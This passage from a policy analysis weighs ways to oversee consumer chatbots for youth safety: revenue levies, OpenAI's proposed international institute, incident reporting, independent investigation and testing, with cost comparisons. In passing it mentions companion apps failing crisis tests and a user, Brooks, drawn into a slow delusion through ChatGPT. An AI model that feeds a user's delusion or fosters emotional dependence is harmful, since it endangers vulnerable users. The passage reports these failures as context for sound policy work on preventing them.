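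| Levy at 1.1% of revenue | $330 million | $220,000 |

The large company would pay a similar amount either way, while the companion app would pay 11 times as much under a levy on revenue. The revenue levy seems fairer, given how badly companion apps did in crisis tests. Applying it only to revenue from consumer chatbots would avoid taxing a company's sales of coding tools, though companies would then argue over which revenue counted.

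Funding researchers also doesn't give them access to companies' usage records. In December 2025, Matias and Epps noted that European regulators were still deciding whether rules on data access for researchers would apply to OpenAI. A levy law could require companies to provide privacy-protected data as well as pay the levy.

### OpenAI's proposed international institute

On 2 June 2026, shortly before the G7 summit, OpenAI called for an international institute for youth AI safety. The institute would collect evidence, share it between countries and develop guidance. OpenAI was open to either a new body or a national AI institute with a global mandate. Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, told Hendrix that the dozen existing national institutes focus on national security and existential risks, so a body devoted to children could fill a gap.

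OpenAI did not propose a budget for the institute or a power to demand records. It separately supports audits and government enforcement, so it may expect regulators to supply the powers the institute lacks. An institute that relied on voluntary contributions would repeat the difficulties of Britain's old system, especially if its largest donor also made the most popular chatbot. A levy could fund the institute, but governments would first have to agree on how to share the cost.

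### How early each would act

| Institution | When it can first act | Approximate cost | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | After a known fault or near miss | Staff to read and follow up reports | Companies, employees, clinicians and users who report |
| Independent investigation | Usually after serious harm | About $140 million a year for the NTSB, across all transport | Lawmakers for access, and others to carry out its advice |
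| Independent testing | Before launch with company access, otherwise on launch day | $20 million a year for the Youth AI Safety Institute | Testers, and parents or regulators who act on the results |
| Compulsory levy | Before harm if it funds tests, after years if it funds long studies | About £100 million a year from British gambling companies | Lawmakers who set it and public bodies that spend it |

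Testing can happen earliest, but it is best at finding failures that appear within minutes. Reporting would be more useful for a slow delusion like Brooks's, if he could have reached a person and not only ChatGPT. An investigation could then establish whether the company's tools had detected the danger and why nobody intervened. Long-term studies funded by a levy are the most promising of the four for emotional dependence, which may produce neither a report nor an obvious accident.

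A state with little money could begin by requiring companies to report deaths and serious injuries within 15 days, since the companies would bear much of the cost. But someone would still have to judge which reports revealed a fault in the chatbot. Virginia, for example, has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law, according to JCOTS.
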